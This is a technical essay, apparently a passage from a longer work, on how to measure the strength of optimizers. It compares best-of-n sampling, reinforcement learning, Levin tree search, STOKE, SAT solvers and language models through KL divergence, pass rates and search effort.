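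Another reply is to replace KL divergence with the proxy score, the quantity being optimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. But reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, and its gold score later peaked higher.

With a verifier, the average proxy score is the pass rate, so this reply amounts to measuring strength by results and has the same weaknesses, such as counting unintended solutions as successes.

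Methods with equal average scores can also differ greatly in how often they produce rare failures. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to complete one sentence with at most two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. All their training methods reached nearly the same average reward, but the one that searched for bad completions made them far less likely than the others did.

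### No-free-lunch theorems

A more general argument against a single scale comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems cover optimizers that learn about a problem only by testing candidates and never test the same one twice. All such optimizers perform equally well after any given number of tests, when performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

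Suppose a verifier accepts exactly one of four candidate programs, and each is equally likely to be the one. An optimizer that tests them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 tests on average. Any other order also needs 2.5, and so does a rule that chooses the next candidate after seeing earlier rejections. But if program 1 is more likely than the others to be accepted, testing it first lowers the average.

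Therefore, no ranking of these optimizers holds for all problems, and a claim about strength has to specify which problems it covers. The theorems don't rule out a ranking on the problems that people actually pose, because real specifications are short and highly structured, while most of the assignments in the average are random lists of scores with no pattern to exploit. The theorems also don't show that strength has several dimensions, since a single number could still rank optimizers on a fixed set of problems.

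The assumption about testing also excludes many optimizers in program synthesis and proof search. A symbolic solver works directly with the formulas in the specification, and a language model reads the theorem before it writes a proof. Either may find an acceptable output on the first attempt, because the specification contains information that they would otherwise have to gather by testing candidates. STOKE comes closer to the theorems' assumptions, since it learns mostly from running its candidates. Even so, its partial credit for nearly correct outputs helps only on problems where programs with similar code tend to behave similarly.

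## What KL divergence measures when a verifier only accepts or rejects

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, holds only if no two outputs have the same score. Formal verification gives every accepted program one score and every rejected program another, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, and they give a simple example in which it overstates the divergence. A model produces one of two outputs with equal probability, and one of them has a higher score. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always returns the better output. This at most doubles that output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

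The problem remains for language models, even though they can write an enormous number of different programs. Gui and colleagues argue that each response is so unlikely that the true divergence is very close to the formula's value. This is reasonable when a reward model gives almost every response its own score, but with a verifier, all accepted programs tie, however unlikely each one is.

### Best-of-n with two scores

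Let p be the pass rate. Suppose best-of-n chooses at random among its accepted draws, or among all its draws if the verifier rejects every one. (Returning the first accepted draw has the same effect.) The probability that it returns an accepted output is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The combined probability of the accepted outputs rises from p to q. Since they all tie, each one becomes more likely by the same factor, q/p. In the same way, the probability of each rejected output changes by the factor (1 − q)/(1 − p). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these factors over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

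KL = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

As n grows, q approaches 1 and the divergence approaches ln(1/p). The two-output example is the case p = 0.5. In the sorting example, where p = 0.001, the limit is 6.91 nats.

| n | Chance of returning an accepted program | KL divergence in nats | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.34 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.71 | 5.91 |
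| 10,000 | 99.995% | 6.91 | 8.21 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 6.91 | 10.51 |

The formula is too high at both ends of the table. With 10 draws, the verifier usually rejects all of them, and best-of-n returns one at random. The formula would be right if best-of-n could pick the best rejected program, but the verifier doesn't rank them. With 100,000 draws, about a hundred programs pass, and the verifier doesn't rank those either. Increasing n from 10,000 to 100,000 adds less than 0.001 nats to the actual KL divergence.

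So we can't convert the k in a pass@k result into nats without knowing the pass rate on each problem. For 256 draws, the formula gives 4.55 nats on every problem, but the true figure is 0.69 nats when the pass rate is one half and about 0.001 nats when it is one in a million.

The way we break ties also affects the KL divergence. Suppose we rank programs by the verifier's verdict, then by length, shortest first. If ties in length are rare, the usual formula is nearly right again, and best-of-10,000 on the sorting task is 8.21 nats from the baseline instead of 6.91. The extra 1.3 nats come almost entirely from selecting short programs, which doesn't change the chance of returning an accepted one.

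Dymetman shows that the two-score equation gives the smallest possible divergence for any policy with pass rate q, whether or not it comes from best-of-n. For example, a trained model that raises the pass rate on the sorting task from 0.001 to 0.5 must diverge from its baseline by at least 2.76 nats. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking reaches this minimum, but with continuous scores it only comes close to the best possible trade-off.

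### The filtered distribution

The limit of best-of-n, as n grows, is the filtered distribution. It gives rejected outputs a probability of zero and divides the baseline probability of each accepted output by p:

filtered(x) = baseline(x) / p, if the verifier accepts x

In the sorting example, the probability of a correct program rises from 0.0008 to 0.8, and the probability of an unintended solution rises from 0.0002 to 0.2. Unintended solutions remain one in five of the accepted programs because two outputs with the same verdict may not be equally correct, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out.

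Sampling from the filtered distribution is simple, if slow: we draw from the baseline until the verifier accepts something. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure for a general score threshold and show that its divergence is exactly ln(1/p). They also found a way to estimate the divergence without knowing p. If the first acceptance comes on draw M, the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

equals ln(1/p) on average. An acceptance on the fourth draw gives an estimate of 1.83 nats, and an acceptance on the first draw gives zero. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many runs is not.

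Dymetman proves that the filtered distribution has the smallest divergence of any policy that always passes. The proof takes only a few lines. Let π be a policy that returns only accepted outputs. For each of these outputs, baseline(x) = p · filtered(x), so

KL(π ‖ baseline) = Σ π(x) · ln [ π(x) / (p · filtered(x)) ]

= ln(1/p) + Σ π(x) · ln [ π(x) / filtered(x) ]

= ln(1/p) + KL(π ‖ filtered)

The first term is the same for every policy whose outputs always pass the verifier. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if π is the filtered distribution.

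This equation splits the divergence into two parts. The first, ln(1/p), is the divergence needed to avoid rejected outputs. The second measures how far the policy departs from the baseline's relative probabilities for accepted outputs, which doesn't affect whether its outputs pass.

### Collapse onto a few proofs

The split explains how a model can gain nats without solving anything more. In an example from Dymetman, a baseline has five possible outputs. The verifier accepts three, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and rejects two, with probability 0.25 each, so the pass rate is 0.5. The table compares three policies that always pass.

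| Policy | ln(1/p) | Divergence from the filtered distribution | Total in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always the output with baseline probability 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
| Always the output with baseline probability 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

The last policy has more than three times the divergence of the first but succeeds no more often. The gap can be much larger in proof search, where a theorem may have a huge number of valid proofs. If p = 0.001 and a model always returns the same proof, which makes up a thousandth of the filtered distribution, its divergence is 13.8 nats, twice the minimum of 6.9.

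Real models also fail some of the time, which adds a third part. For any policy with pass rate q, the divergence is the sum of

- the minimum for that pass rate, q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))
- q times the divergence of its accepted outputs from the filtered distribution
- 1 − q times the divergence of its rejected outputs from the baseline's rejected outputs

Suppose a model passes the sorting task half the time, always with the same program, and that program makes up 1% of the filtered distribution. Even if the model's failures look like the baseline's, its divergence is 2.76 + 0.5 · ln 100, or 5.06 nats. If training also changes the style of its failed attempts, the divergence is higher. Of the three parts, only the first, here 2.76 nats, is unavoidable at a given pass rate.

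Kruszewski and colleagues measured this kind of narrowing in Lean. They recorded which lemmas the model used at each step of the generated proofs and calculated the entropy of these choices, which is higher when the choices are more varied. An entropy of 4.14 nats corresponds to an even choice among about 63 lemmas, and 2.60 nats to an even choice among about 13.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of lemma choices in nats |
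|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Training towards the filtered distribution, set to favour coverage | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |

Repeating one valid proof doesn't hurt the model on the theorem it proves, but it does on harder theorems, where the only proofs within reach may use approaches the model now rarely tries. That would explain why GRPO has the highest pass@1 in the table but the lowest pass@256.

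The most extreme case was a theorem on which the GRPO model produced 16 identical proofs in 16 attempts. The starting model already gave this proof a high probability, so the collapse probably added little divergence. If the proof made up a fifth of the filtered distribution, the collapse added 1.6 nats. This fits He and colleagues' finding that GRPO mainly reinforces proofs that are already likely. They note that the GRPO objective itself does not favour likely proofs, and suspect that the bias comes from how the optimizer updates the model. Extra divergence is therefore a poor measure of collapse as well as of success, since a model can lose nearly all its variety while adding little divergence.

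*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes a more direct measure. It groups valid solutions by approach, calculates the entropy over these groups among a model's successes, and raises e to that power to get an effective number of approaches. If each accepted output in the five-output example is a separate approach, this number is 2.86 for the filtered distribution and 1 for a policy that always returns one output. Moving probability from failures to successes doesn't change the number if the successes keep their relative proportions. Renaming variables doesn't change it either, but does increase the KL divergence.

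### Why training does not reach the filtered distribution

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the baseline, so that the model maximizes

pass rate − β · KL(policy ‖ baseline)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman shows that the ideal policy under this objective approaches the filtered distribution as β shrinks towards zero. With no penalty at all, as in the standard GRPO run of Kruszewski and colleagues, nothing favours the filtered distribution over other policies that always pass.

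A small penalty often fails to preserve variety in practice because a slight gain in pass rate can outweigh a large loss of variety. In the five-output example, a policy that passes 93% of the time and keeps the accepted outputs in their original proportions is 0.44 nats from the baseline. A policy that passes 98% of the time but returns the same output 88% of the time is 1.22 nats away. If the penalty coefficient β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher.

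This matters when a model cannot represent the filtered distribution exactly. Dymetman demonstrates it with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which the verifier accepts if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. In the model being trained, the choice of last token depends only on the second token, not on the first. The easiest way to pass reliably is therefore to use the same token throughout. At β = 0.1, the trained model produced 0, 0, 0 in 97% of cases, whereas the filtered distribution gives almost half its probability to the six valid sequences with a different token in the middle. Models that could represent the filtered distribution also collapsed at low β when training started from the baseline. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the problem.

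The value of β is not a good measure of optimizer strength either. For the ideal policy to pass 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the baseline passes 10% of the time, but about 0.45 if the baseline passes half the time.

### Selection achieved and effort spent

With a pass rate of p, sampling until the verifier accepts takes 1/p draws on average and achieves a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats. The average number of draws therefore grows exponentially with the divergence. For example, achieving 0.69 nats takes an average of two draws at a pass rate of one half, while achieving 13.8 nats takes an average of a million draws at a pass rate of one in a million.

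This is a special case of a result about importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by weighting samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the first distribution from the second. For the filtered distribution, KL is ln(1/p), so exp(KL) is 1/p. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) applies the result to distributions restricted to a rare event, such as a verifier's acceptance, and gives an exact condition for sample sizes near the threshold, which the earlier work had left open.

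For a collapsed policy, exp(KL) overstates the number of baseline samples needed to match the optimizer. The policy that always returns the output with baseline probability 0.10 has a divergence of ln 10, so exp(KL) is 10. The baseline takes ten draws on average to produce that particular output, but only two to produce one that passes.

The exponential number of samples is also needed only for blind sampling, in which the verifier checks nothing until an output is complete. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares blind sampling with a search that checks each token. In its example, the model writes D binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. Each call to the model produces one digit, so blind sampling needs D · 2^D calls on average. The search uses a process verifier, which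 checks whether a partial string can still lead to an acceptable one, and redraws each digit until the verifier accepts it. This takes two calls per digit on average, or 2D in total.

For D = 10, blind sampling takes 10,240 calls and the step-by-step search takes 20. Both always return the same string, so both have a divergence of ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats. The two methods differ in effort by a factor of about 500, but KL divergence measures only the selection they achieve.

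On other tasks, no clever search exists. Botta and colleagues describe a model that writes D binary digits. The first D − 1 are random, and the model chooses the last so that the total number of ones is odd, unless the first D − 1 digits match a single secret string, in which case it makes the total even. The task is to find a string with an even total that the model could have written. Without a process verifier, any algorithm has to search for the secret string, which takes on the order of 2^(D−1) calls. With D = 11, success again corresponds to 6.93 nats, but takes on the order of a thousand calls instead of 20.

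A process verifier can also require a lot of computation. Botta and colleagues show that producing an acceptable string can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, even when checking a complete string is easy. A perfect process verifier would make such a task easy, so the verifier itself would have to do the hard computation. Lean does part of this job by rejecting invalid tactics immediately, but it doesn't decide whether the remaining goals are provable.

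Checking each step can also change how often a search returns each accepted output. Suppose a model writes two random binary digits, and the verifier accepts any string except 11. The filtered distribution gives 00, 01 and 10 a probability of one third each. A step-by-step search accepts either first digit, since both can lead to an acceptable string. But if the first digit is 1, the second must be 0, so the search returns 10 half the time and each of the other two strings a quarter of the time. Its divergence from the model is 0.35 nats, compared with 0.29 for the filtered distribution. Both produce only accepted strings, and the extra 0.06 nats come only from the order in which the search makes its choices.

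## Whether solvers and stochastic search have a baseline distribution

Unlike a language model, a deterministic solver has no obvious baseline distribution. If we run it twice on the same specification, it returns the same program x both times, and its KL divergence reduces to

KL = ln [ 1 / baseline(x) ]

If the baseline is the solver itself, baseline(x) is 1 and the divergence is zero. Any other value depends entirely on what other baseline someone supplies. That baseline could come from the order in which the solver tries candidates, from randomized runs, from the probabilities inside a search like STOKE, or from a language model.

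### The order of enumeration

Suppose an enumerative solver tries a million candidate programs and only the last is accepted. If we treat the candidates as equally likely, a random draw would pick the accepted one with probability one in a million, so the solver scores ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

The solver's success determines the size of the range. An improved solver that reaches the same program at candidate 1,000 scores only 6.9 nats. The score is the logarithm of the work done, so a solver that wastes more effort appears stronger.

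Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, runs all possible programs in parallel and gives each program of length ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the total time. If an ℓ-bit program needs t steps to produce and check a solution, the search finishes within about 2^ℓ · t steps. For example, if a 10-bit program needs 1,000 steps, the search finishes within about a million.

The logarithm of that total is ℓ + log₂ t. Levin's Kt complexity of an output is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that produce it. One extra bit of program length therefore adds as much to the sum as doubling the running time.

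Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, use the same sum to define difficulty and explain why its exchange rate between program length and running time makes sense. Suppose the solution is one of 2^20 candidates. A short program can try them all, which takes about 2^20 steps. Another can store the solution, typically in about 20 bits, and print it in almost no time. The sum is about 20 bits for both programs, apart from constants. The paper also requires the program to output a certificate of correctness, because otherwise "print 1" would make every problem whose answer is 1 look trivial.

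Kt nearly puts knowledge and search on a common scale, but it measures the problem, since it takes the minimum over all possible solvers. To score one solver, we would have to add its length to the logarithm of its running time. The source code of a modern SMT solver runs to millions of bits, while a year of computing at a billion steps per second adds only 55. A language model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would add about 500 billion bits, so the score would hardly depend on the search. Program length also depends on the programming language. Theorists can ignore this because a change of language adds only a constant, but a constant of 100 bits would be much larger than the difference between 13.8 and 6.9 nats.

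### Levin tree search

The idea works better when the search already has a source of probabilities. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted it to trees in which a policy gives each branch a probability. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, is deterministic. It always expands the node with the lowest cost

cost = d / π

where d is the number of nodes on the path from the root and π is the product of the probabilities along the path.

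Ordering nodes by probability alone can fail. If one branch has probability 1/2 and leads to an endless chain with no further choices, every node in the chain keeps that probability. The search follows the chain forever and never tries a solution with probability 1/4. Ordering nodes by depth divided by probability, lowest first, avoids this because the value rises with each step along the chain, so the search eventually expands other branches.

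Orseau and colleagues proved that the search reaches a solution after at most c expansions, where c is the lowest ratio of depth d to probability π among the solutions. By then, every node it has expanded has a ratio of at most c, so each leaf of the explored tree has a depth of at most c times its probability. The number of explored nodes is at most the sum of the leaf depths, and this sum is at most c because the leaf probabilities add up to at most 1.

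The earlier example of a five-tactic proof had a path probability of 0.001. Counting the root, its path has six nodes, so Levin tree search needs at most 6,000 expansions. In logarithms,

ln(expansions) ≤ ln(1/π) + ln d = 6.9 + 1.8 = 8.7 nats

The first term is the KL divergence from the policy of a distribution that always returns this proof. The policy is thus a natural baseline for a deterministic search, and the search's divergence from it limits the search effort. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses a language model's probabilities as the policy, so the search has the same baseline as ordinary sampling from the model.

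*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower limit on the search effort that is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of roughly the number of choices at each node times the average depth of the leaves. The upper limit is therefore fairly tight when the search has only the policy to guide it.

With better guidance, a search can expand far fewer nodes than the limit. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) describes a binary tree with one solution at depth d and a heuristic that marks the path to it. The search expands d + 1 nodes, while the policy guarantees a limit of (d + 1) · 2^(d+1). For d = 20, the search expands 21 nodes and the limit is 44 million. The divergence is 13.9 nats with or without the heuristic. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) instead reduces the effort by starting searches from intermediate nodes as well as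 from the root.

Even with the same policy, whether sampling or Levin tree search is better depends on how the solutions are spread. Sampling benefits from the total probability of all solutions, while the guarantee for Levin tree search depends only on the best one. If a theorem has 1,000 proofs, each six nodes deep and with probability one in a million, sampling needs at most 6,000 expansions on average, but Levin tree search is only guaranteed to finish within 6 million. For a single solution at depth 20 in a binary tree, Levin tree search needs about 2 million expansions and sampling about 22 million, because independent samples repeat the same steps.

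### Randomized runs and restarts

Many solvers make random choices, and we can randomize others by changing a seed or reordering the input. We could then treat one run, stopped after t steps, as a draw from the baseline. The pass rate is the share of runs that finish within t steps.

This makes the score depend on the time limit. In a hypothetical example, half of a solver's runs finish after 1,000 steps and the other half after 1,000,000. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the pass rate is 0.5 and a success scores 0.69 nats. With a limit of 1,000,000 steps, every run passes and a success scores 0 nats. A limit below 1,000 steps gives a pass rate of zero and no finite score.

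The same example shows why solvers restart. A single run takes 500,500 steps on average, but if we restart after every 1,000 steps, we need two runs on average, or 2,000 steps. *Adaptive Restarts for Stochastic Synthesis* (Koenig, Padon and Aiken, 2021) calls running times heavy-tailed when the mean is much larger than the median, as happens when a few runs take a very long time.

They traced these tails to plateaus, where the search wanders among programs of nearly equal cost. For example, there are many ways to write a program that returns its input unchanged, and moving between them makes no progress. A restart helps when several routes lead to a solution and some have much longer plateaus than others, because it gives the search another chance at a short route. If there is only one route, a restart loses progress and slows the search.

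The best time limit is usually unknown. The Luby schedule, named after Michael Luby, gets around this by using limits in the proportions

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

so that it spends about the same total time on each length of run. If the best fixed limit gives an average time of T, the schedule takes on the order of T ln T, and no schedule can guarantee better without information about the running times. Orseau and colleagues used a simpler sequence (1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8, …) to sample paths in a tree when the depth of the solution is unknown, also at the price of a logarithmic factor.

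Koenig and colleagues improved on this by running searches side by side and giving more time to those with lower cost-function values. On two sets totaling 1,600 problems, their method was from 1.7 to more than 10 times as fast as never restarting, and up to 5.5 times as fast as the Luby schedule. The search used the same program edits throughout, so the gain came from how the method divided time among runs, and a baseline built from single runs would miss much of it.

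Rewriting the problem can also create a spread of running times. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) studied stochastic SAT solvers on logically equivalent versions of the same formulas. They found that the running times had a long tail and proved that restarts help in such cases.

A distribution of a solver's running times doesn't give us a distribution of its outputs. A solver might return the same program on every run, sometimes after a second and sometimes after a day. We could know its speed in detail and still have no baseline probability for the program.

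### The distributions inside a Markov chain search

STOKE seems more promising, because it is built on a method for drawing samples from a distribution. If its random edits went on forever, it would visit each program with probability proportional to

exp(−β · cost)

which is its stationary distribution. With β = 0, the cost has no effect and all programs are equally likely. A larger β favours programs with lower costs. We could therefore take the uniform distribution as the baseline and measure how far the stationary distribution has moved from it.

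The stationary distribution of a stochastic search can be very different from the distribution of programs the search returns. Suppose there are a million programs, one of which is correct, and each of the others fails all 20 stored examples. Alur and colleagues use the number of failures as the cost and set β = 0.5 by default. With these settings, the stationary distribution gives the correct program a probability of only 2.2%, and its KL divergence from the uniform baseline is 0.19 nats. But the solver stops as soon as the verifier accepts a program, so if it runs long enough, it always returns the correct one, which is a divergence of 13.8 nats.

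Real searches also stop long before they approach the stationary distribution. In one example from Schkufza and colleagues, STOKE found a better algorithm for a multiplication routine than the compiler's. To reach it from the compiler's code by small edits, the search would have to build the new algorithm beside the old one, with the cost function rising throughout, and then delete the old one. The search is guaranteed to do this eventually, but they considered the probability of it happening in any reasonable time too low to be useful. STOKE therefore begins one phase of its search from randomly chosen instructions.

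Some variants lack even the theoretical guarantee. Koenig and colleagues start from a program that always returns zero, and acknowledge that their system does not satisfy the theory's assumptions. In *Learning to superoptimize programs*, the guarantee requires each edit to be as likely as its reversal, but learned edit probabilities might not meet this condition.

The starting distribution is another candidate for the baseline. Alur and colleagues' stochastic solver starts from a random expression of a given size. For the maximum of two integers, there are 768 expressions of size six, so any particular one scores ln 768, or 6.6 nats. Four of them compute the maximum, because we can swap x and y or reverse the comparison. A random start is correct with probability 1/192, or 5.3 nats.

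We could instead use the probabilities of the next edit, but these change as the search moves from one program to another. From the expression "if x ≤ 0 then y else x", a single random edit produces a correct program about one time in 20, a surprisal of 3.0 nats. Two edits earlier, the surprisal could have been much higher.

A better baseline for this kind of search is the same random walk, run for the same number of steps but ignoring the cost. Comparing the two isolates the cost function's contribution. This comparison doesn't apply to an enumerative solver or a language model, because neither makes the edits that the random walk consists of.

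### Scoring every answer under one language model

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including a program that a solver produced. This lets us score all optimizers against the same baseline, a method we can call cross-scoring.

Suppose an enumerative solver succeeds at candidate 1,000,000, and a language model has a pass rate of 0.001 on the same problem. Taking logarithms gives an apparent 13.8 nats of selection for the solver and 6.9 for sampling from the model. We can't use the difference to judge which optimizer is stronger, because 13.8 is based on a position in the solver's list and 6.9 on how often the model succeeds.

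To compare them, we need the probability of each answer under the same distribution. Let E be the enumerator's program and M a different accepted program from the language model. M cannot be among the enumerator's first million candidates, because E was the first accepted one. Suppose M is among the first billion, and the language model gives the exact text of M a probability of 0.0001 and the unusual text of E a log probability of −25. The table shows the scores of two optimizers, one that always returns E and one that always returns M.

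| Baseline and measure | Always E | Always M |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the first million candidates, KL divergence | 13.8 nats | infinite |
| Uniform over the first billion candidates, KL divergence | 20.7 nats | 20.7 nats |
| Language model, KL divergence | 25 nats | 9.2 nats |
| Language model, tail probability | 6.9 nats | 6.9 nats |

M scores higher, the same or lower, depending on the row. The last row gives equal scores because the verifier accepts both programs.

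The 25 nats are also hard to interpret, because the same program can be written as many different texts by changing variable names or spacing. Suppose a program has 10,000 texts, each with probability 10^−7. A solver that always returns one of them scores 16.1 nats. The probability of getting the program in any form is 0.001, which corresponds to 6.9 nats, so the other 9.2 nats come from the choice of text.

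*Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2025) explains that an enumerator usually keeps only one of any group of programs that give the same outputs on the stored inputs, which is why the solver in Alur and colleagues stored 80 of its 200 expressions. A language model, by contrast, can give the same answer many times. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) repeatedly sampled a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. On a set of tasks about distributed protocols, only 7,326 of its 16,824 answers were distinct from its other answers to the same problem. On one task that required a recursive function, its 516 answers included only two distinct ones.

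In principle, we could add up the probabilities of all texts that behave identically and compare behaviours instead of texts, which would never increase the divergence. But nobody can list all the texts, and no algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. A solver often can for short programs without loops, so for those we could sample from the model and count the answers equivalent to a given program. This works only if such answers are common enough to appear in the sample.

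The tail probability avoids the duplicates because it gives every accepted answer to a problem the same score. That score measures how hard the problem is for the model, and we can still compare optimizers by adding up the scores of the problems each one solves. This scale is usable, but it is close to measuring strength by results, with more credit for problems that the chosen model finds hard. If the model fails in all of 1,000 draws, we learn only that the problem's score is probably above about 5.8 nats.

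The model's pass rate also depends on the language it writes in. Egolf and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Qwen for controllers in two formats, AIGER, which describes circuits, and SMV, the input language of a verification tool. GPT-5 solved 150 of 433 problems in AIGER and 229 in SMV, while Qwen solved 4 and 50. Cross-scoring therefore requires fixing the prompt and output format as well as the model.

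### Clause learning

A baseline distribution over candidates is hardest to define for modern SAT solvers, and the SMT solvers built on them, because they do much of their work without trying candidates.

A SAT solver usually takes a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. The solver picks a value for one variable, derives the other values that must follow, and then picks again. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of its choices caused it and adds a new clause that forbids that combination, a step called clause learning.

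Suppose a problem has 20 variables, and two of its clauses are

(not a) or (not b) or c

(not a) or (not b) or (not c)

The solver guesses that a and b are both true. The first clause then requires c to be true and the second requires it to be false. The solver learns the clause "(not a) or (not b)", so it will never make both guesses again. The new clause rules out 262,144 of the 1,048,576 possible assignments before the solver has completed any of them.

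It is unclear how many candidates this counts as. The solver completed no assignments, but it excluded a quarter of a million in only a few steps. We could also measure how much the set of remaining assignments has shrunk. If three quarters remain, the reduction is ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. But learned clauses overlap, so we can't add up their contributions, and counting the remaining assignments is generally much harder than finding one that works.

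Restarts don't provide a baseline either. Koenig and colleagues note that SAT solvers usually keep information such as learned clauses when they restart. Later runs therefore build on earlier ones and are not independent draws.

Some problems have no solution, and a solver can prove it. For example, four clauses can together forbid every combination of values for a and b. Even if the problem has 98 other variables, and so 2^100 assignments, the solver can rule them all out in a few steps. Sampling could never establish that no solution exists. The pass rate p is zero, so the selection score ln(1/p) is infinite, and there is no output to score under a language model. This matters in program synthesis because an SMT solver verifies a program by showing that no input violates the specification.

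In the synthesis loop, a symbolic solver can use the same kind of reasoning to exclude many programs at once. In Alur and colleagues' run on the maximum of two integers, the symbolic solver submitted three programs for verification, compared with five for the enumerative solver. Yet it was generally the slowest of the three solvers on their benchmarks, perhaps because it did a lot of reasoning about each candidate.

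### Different families on the same tasks

We can still compare the families directly by giving them the same problems. Alur and colleagues used problems that included 57 tasks derived from 20 bit-manipulation puzzles. The symbolic solver failed to finish 29 of these tasks, while Sketch, a more finely tuned symbolic system, failed on only 11. Much of the symbolic solver's weakness therefore came from its implementation. The enumerative solver was usually the fastest in these tests, and it also won the first SyGuS-Comp, a 2014 competition with five solvers and 250 benchmarks.

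The grammar, which lists the operations a program may use, also affected the times. Some grammars contained only the operations needed for the solution, and others contained many more. A larger grammar spreads a uniform baseline over more programs, so the same solution counts for more nats. Alur and colleagues found that the solvers could sometimes discard the unnecessary programs with little computation, in which case the extra nats would not reflect extra difficulty.

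*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* later compared learned and stochastic search. It introduced AlphaDev, which combines a neural network with tree search to write short sorting routines in machine code. AlphaDev's developers adapted STOKE's method to the same instructions and gave it at least as much hardware and time. AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs in any task, while the stochastic search explored up to 31 trillion. When it started from nothing, the stochastic search consistently did worse than AlphaDev.

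If every program counted as one baseline draw, 31 trillion programs would correspond to 31.1 nats and 12 million to 16.3, so the weaker optimizer would be ahead by almost 15 nats. When the stochastic search instead started from a nearly optimal routine, it used less computation than AlphaDev to find branchless routines for sorting three, four or five elements, and their speed was competitive. But the starting routine contained knowledge that the search would otherwise have had to find.

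The result also does not show that learned search is better at this task in general, because good pruning mattered more than the type of optimizer. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, tested several existing synthesis methods and found that none could handle more than three elements. Their own enumerative search, with pruning rules designed for sorting, found routines on an ordinary laptop in about a hundredth of the time AlphaDev took.

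Egolf and colleagues compared language models with a leading symbolic solver in each of four areas. Every system had 10 minutes per problem, or 15 for recursive functions. Qwen kept sampling until an answer passed or time ran out, without feedback on why earlier answers had failed. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, had one attempt.

| Task | Problems | Symbolic solver | Qwen | GPT-5 |
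|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers from rules about behaviour over time | 433 | 396 | 50 | 229 |
| Expressions that follow a grammar | 148 | 137 | 96 | 143 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 39 | 41 |

The table uses the models' better output format for the controllers. The separate verification step confirmed 354 of the solver's 396 answers and timed out on the other 42.

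The symbolic solvers and language models had equal time limits but unequal computing resources. The solvers ran on ordinary processors and Qwen on a data-centre accelerator, while OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5's hardware. Egolf and colleagues wanted to equalize computing power multiplied by time, but found no way to measure it across such different machines.

The gap between the symbolic solver and Qwen was also much larger in candidates tried than in time. On the recursive functions they solved, the solver tried 496 candidates on average and Qwen 1.3, a ratio of about 380. Qwen was only about four times as fast (9 seconds against 39), and it ran on much more powerful hardware.

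Small changes to the specification also affected the results. For the protocols, answers had to follow a grammar that the symbolic solver used to guide its search. When Egolf and colleagues dropped this requirement for the language models, GPT-5 solved 149 problems instead of 136, overtaking the solver's 140. The systems also failed on different problems. In the grammar-based tasks, GPT-5 solved 10 that the symbolic solver missed, and the solver solved 4 that neither language model solved.

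Time comparisons also depend on how each tool is implemented. *Herb.jl* (2025) warns that synthesizers are hard to compare because some store earlier results, use better data structures or run in a faster programming language. *Narcissus* (2026), which uses an approximation of a language model to guide enumeration, therefore reports results against both the number of programs enumerated, which is the same on any hardware, and elapsed time, which includes the time spent on guidance.

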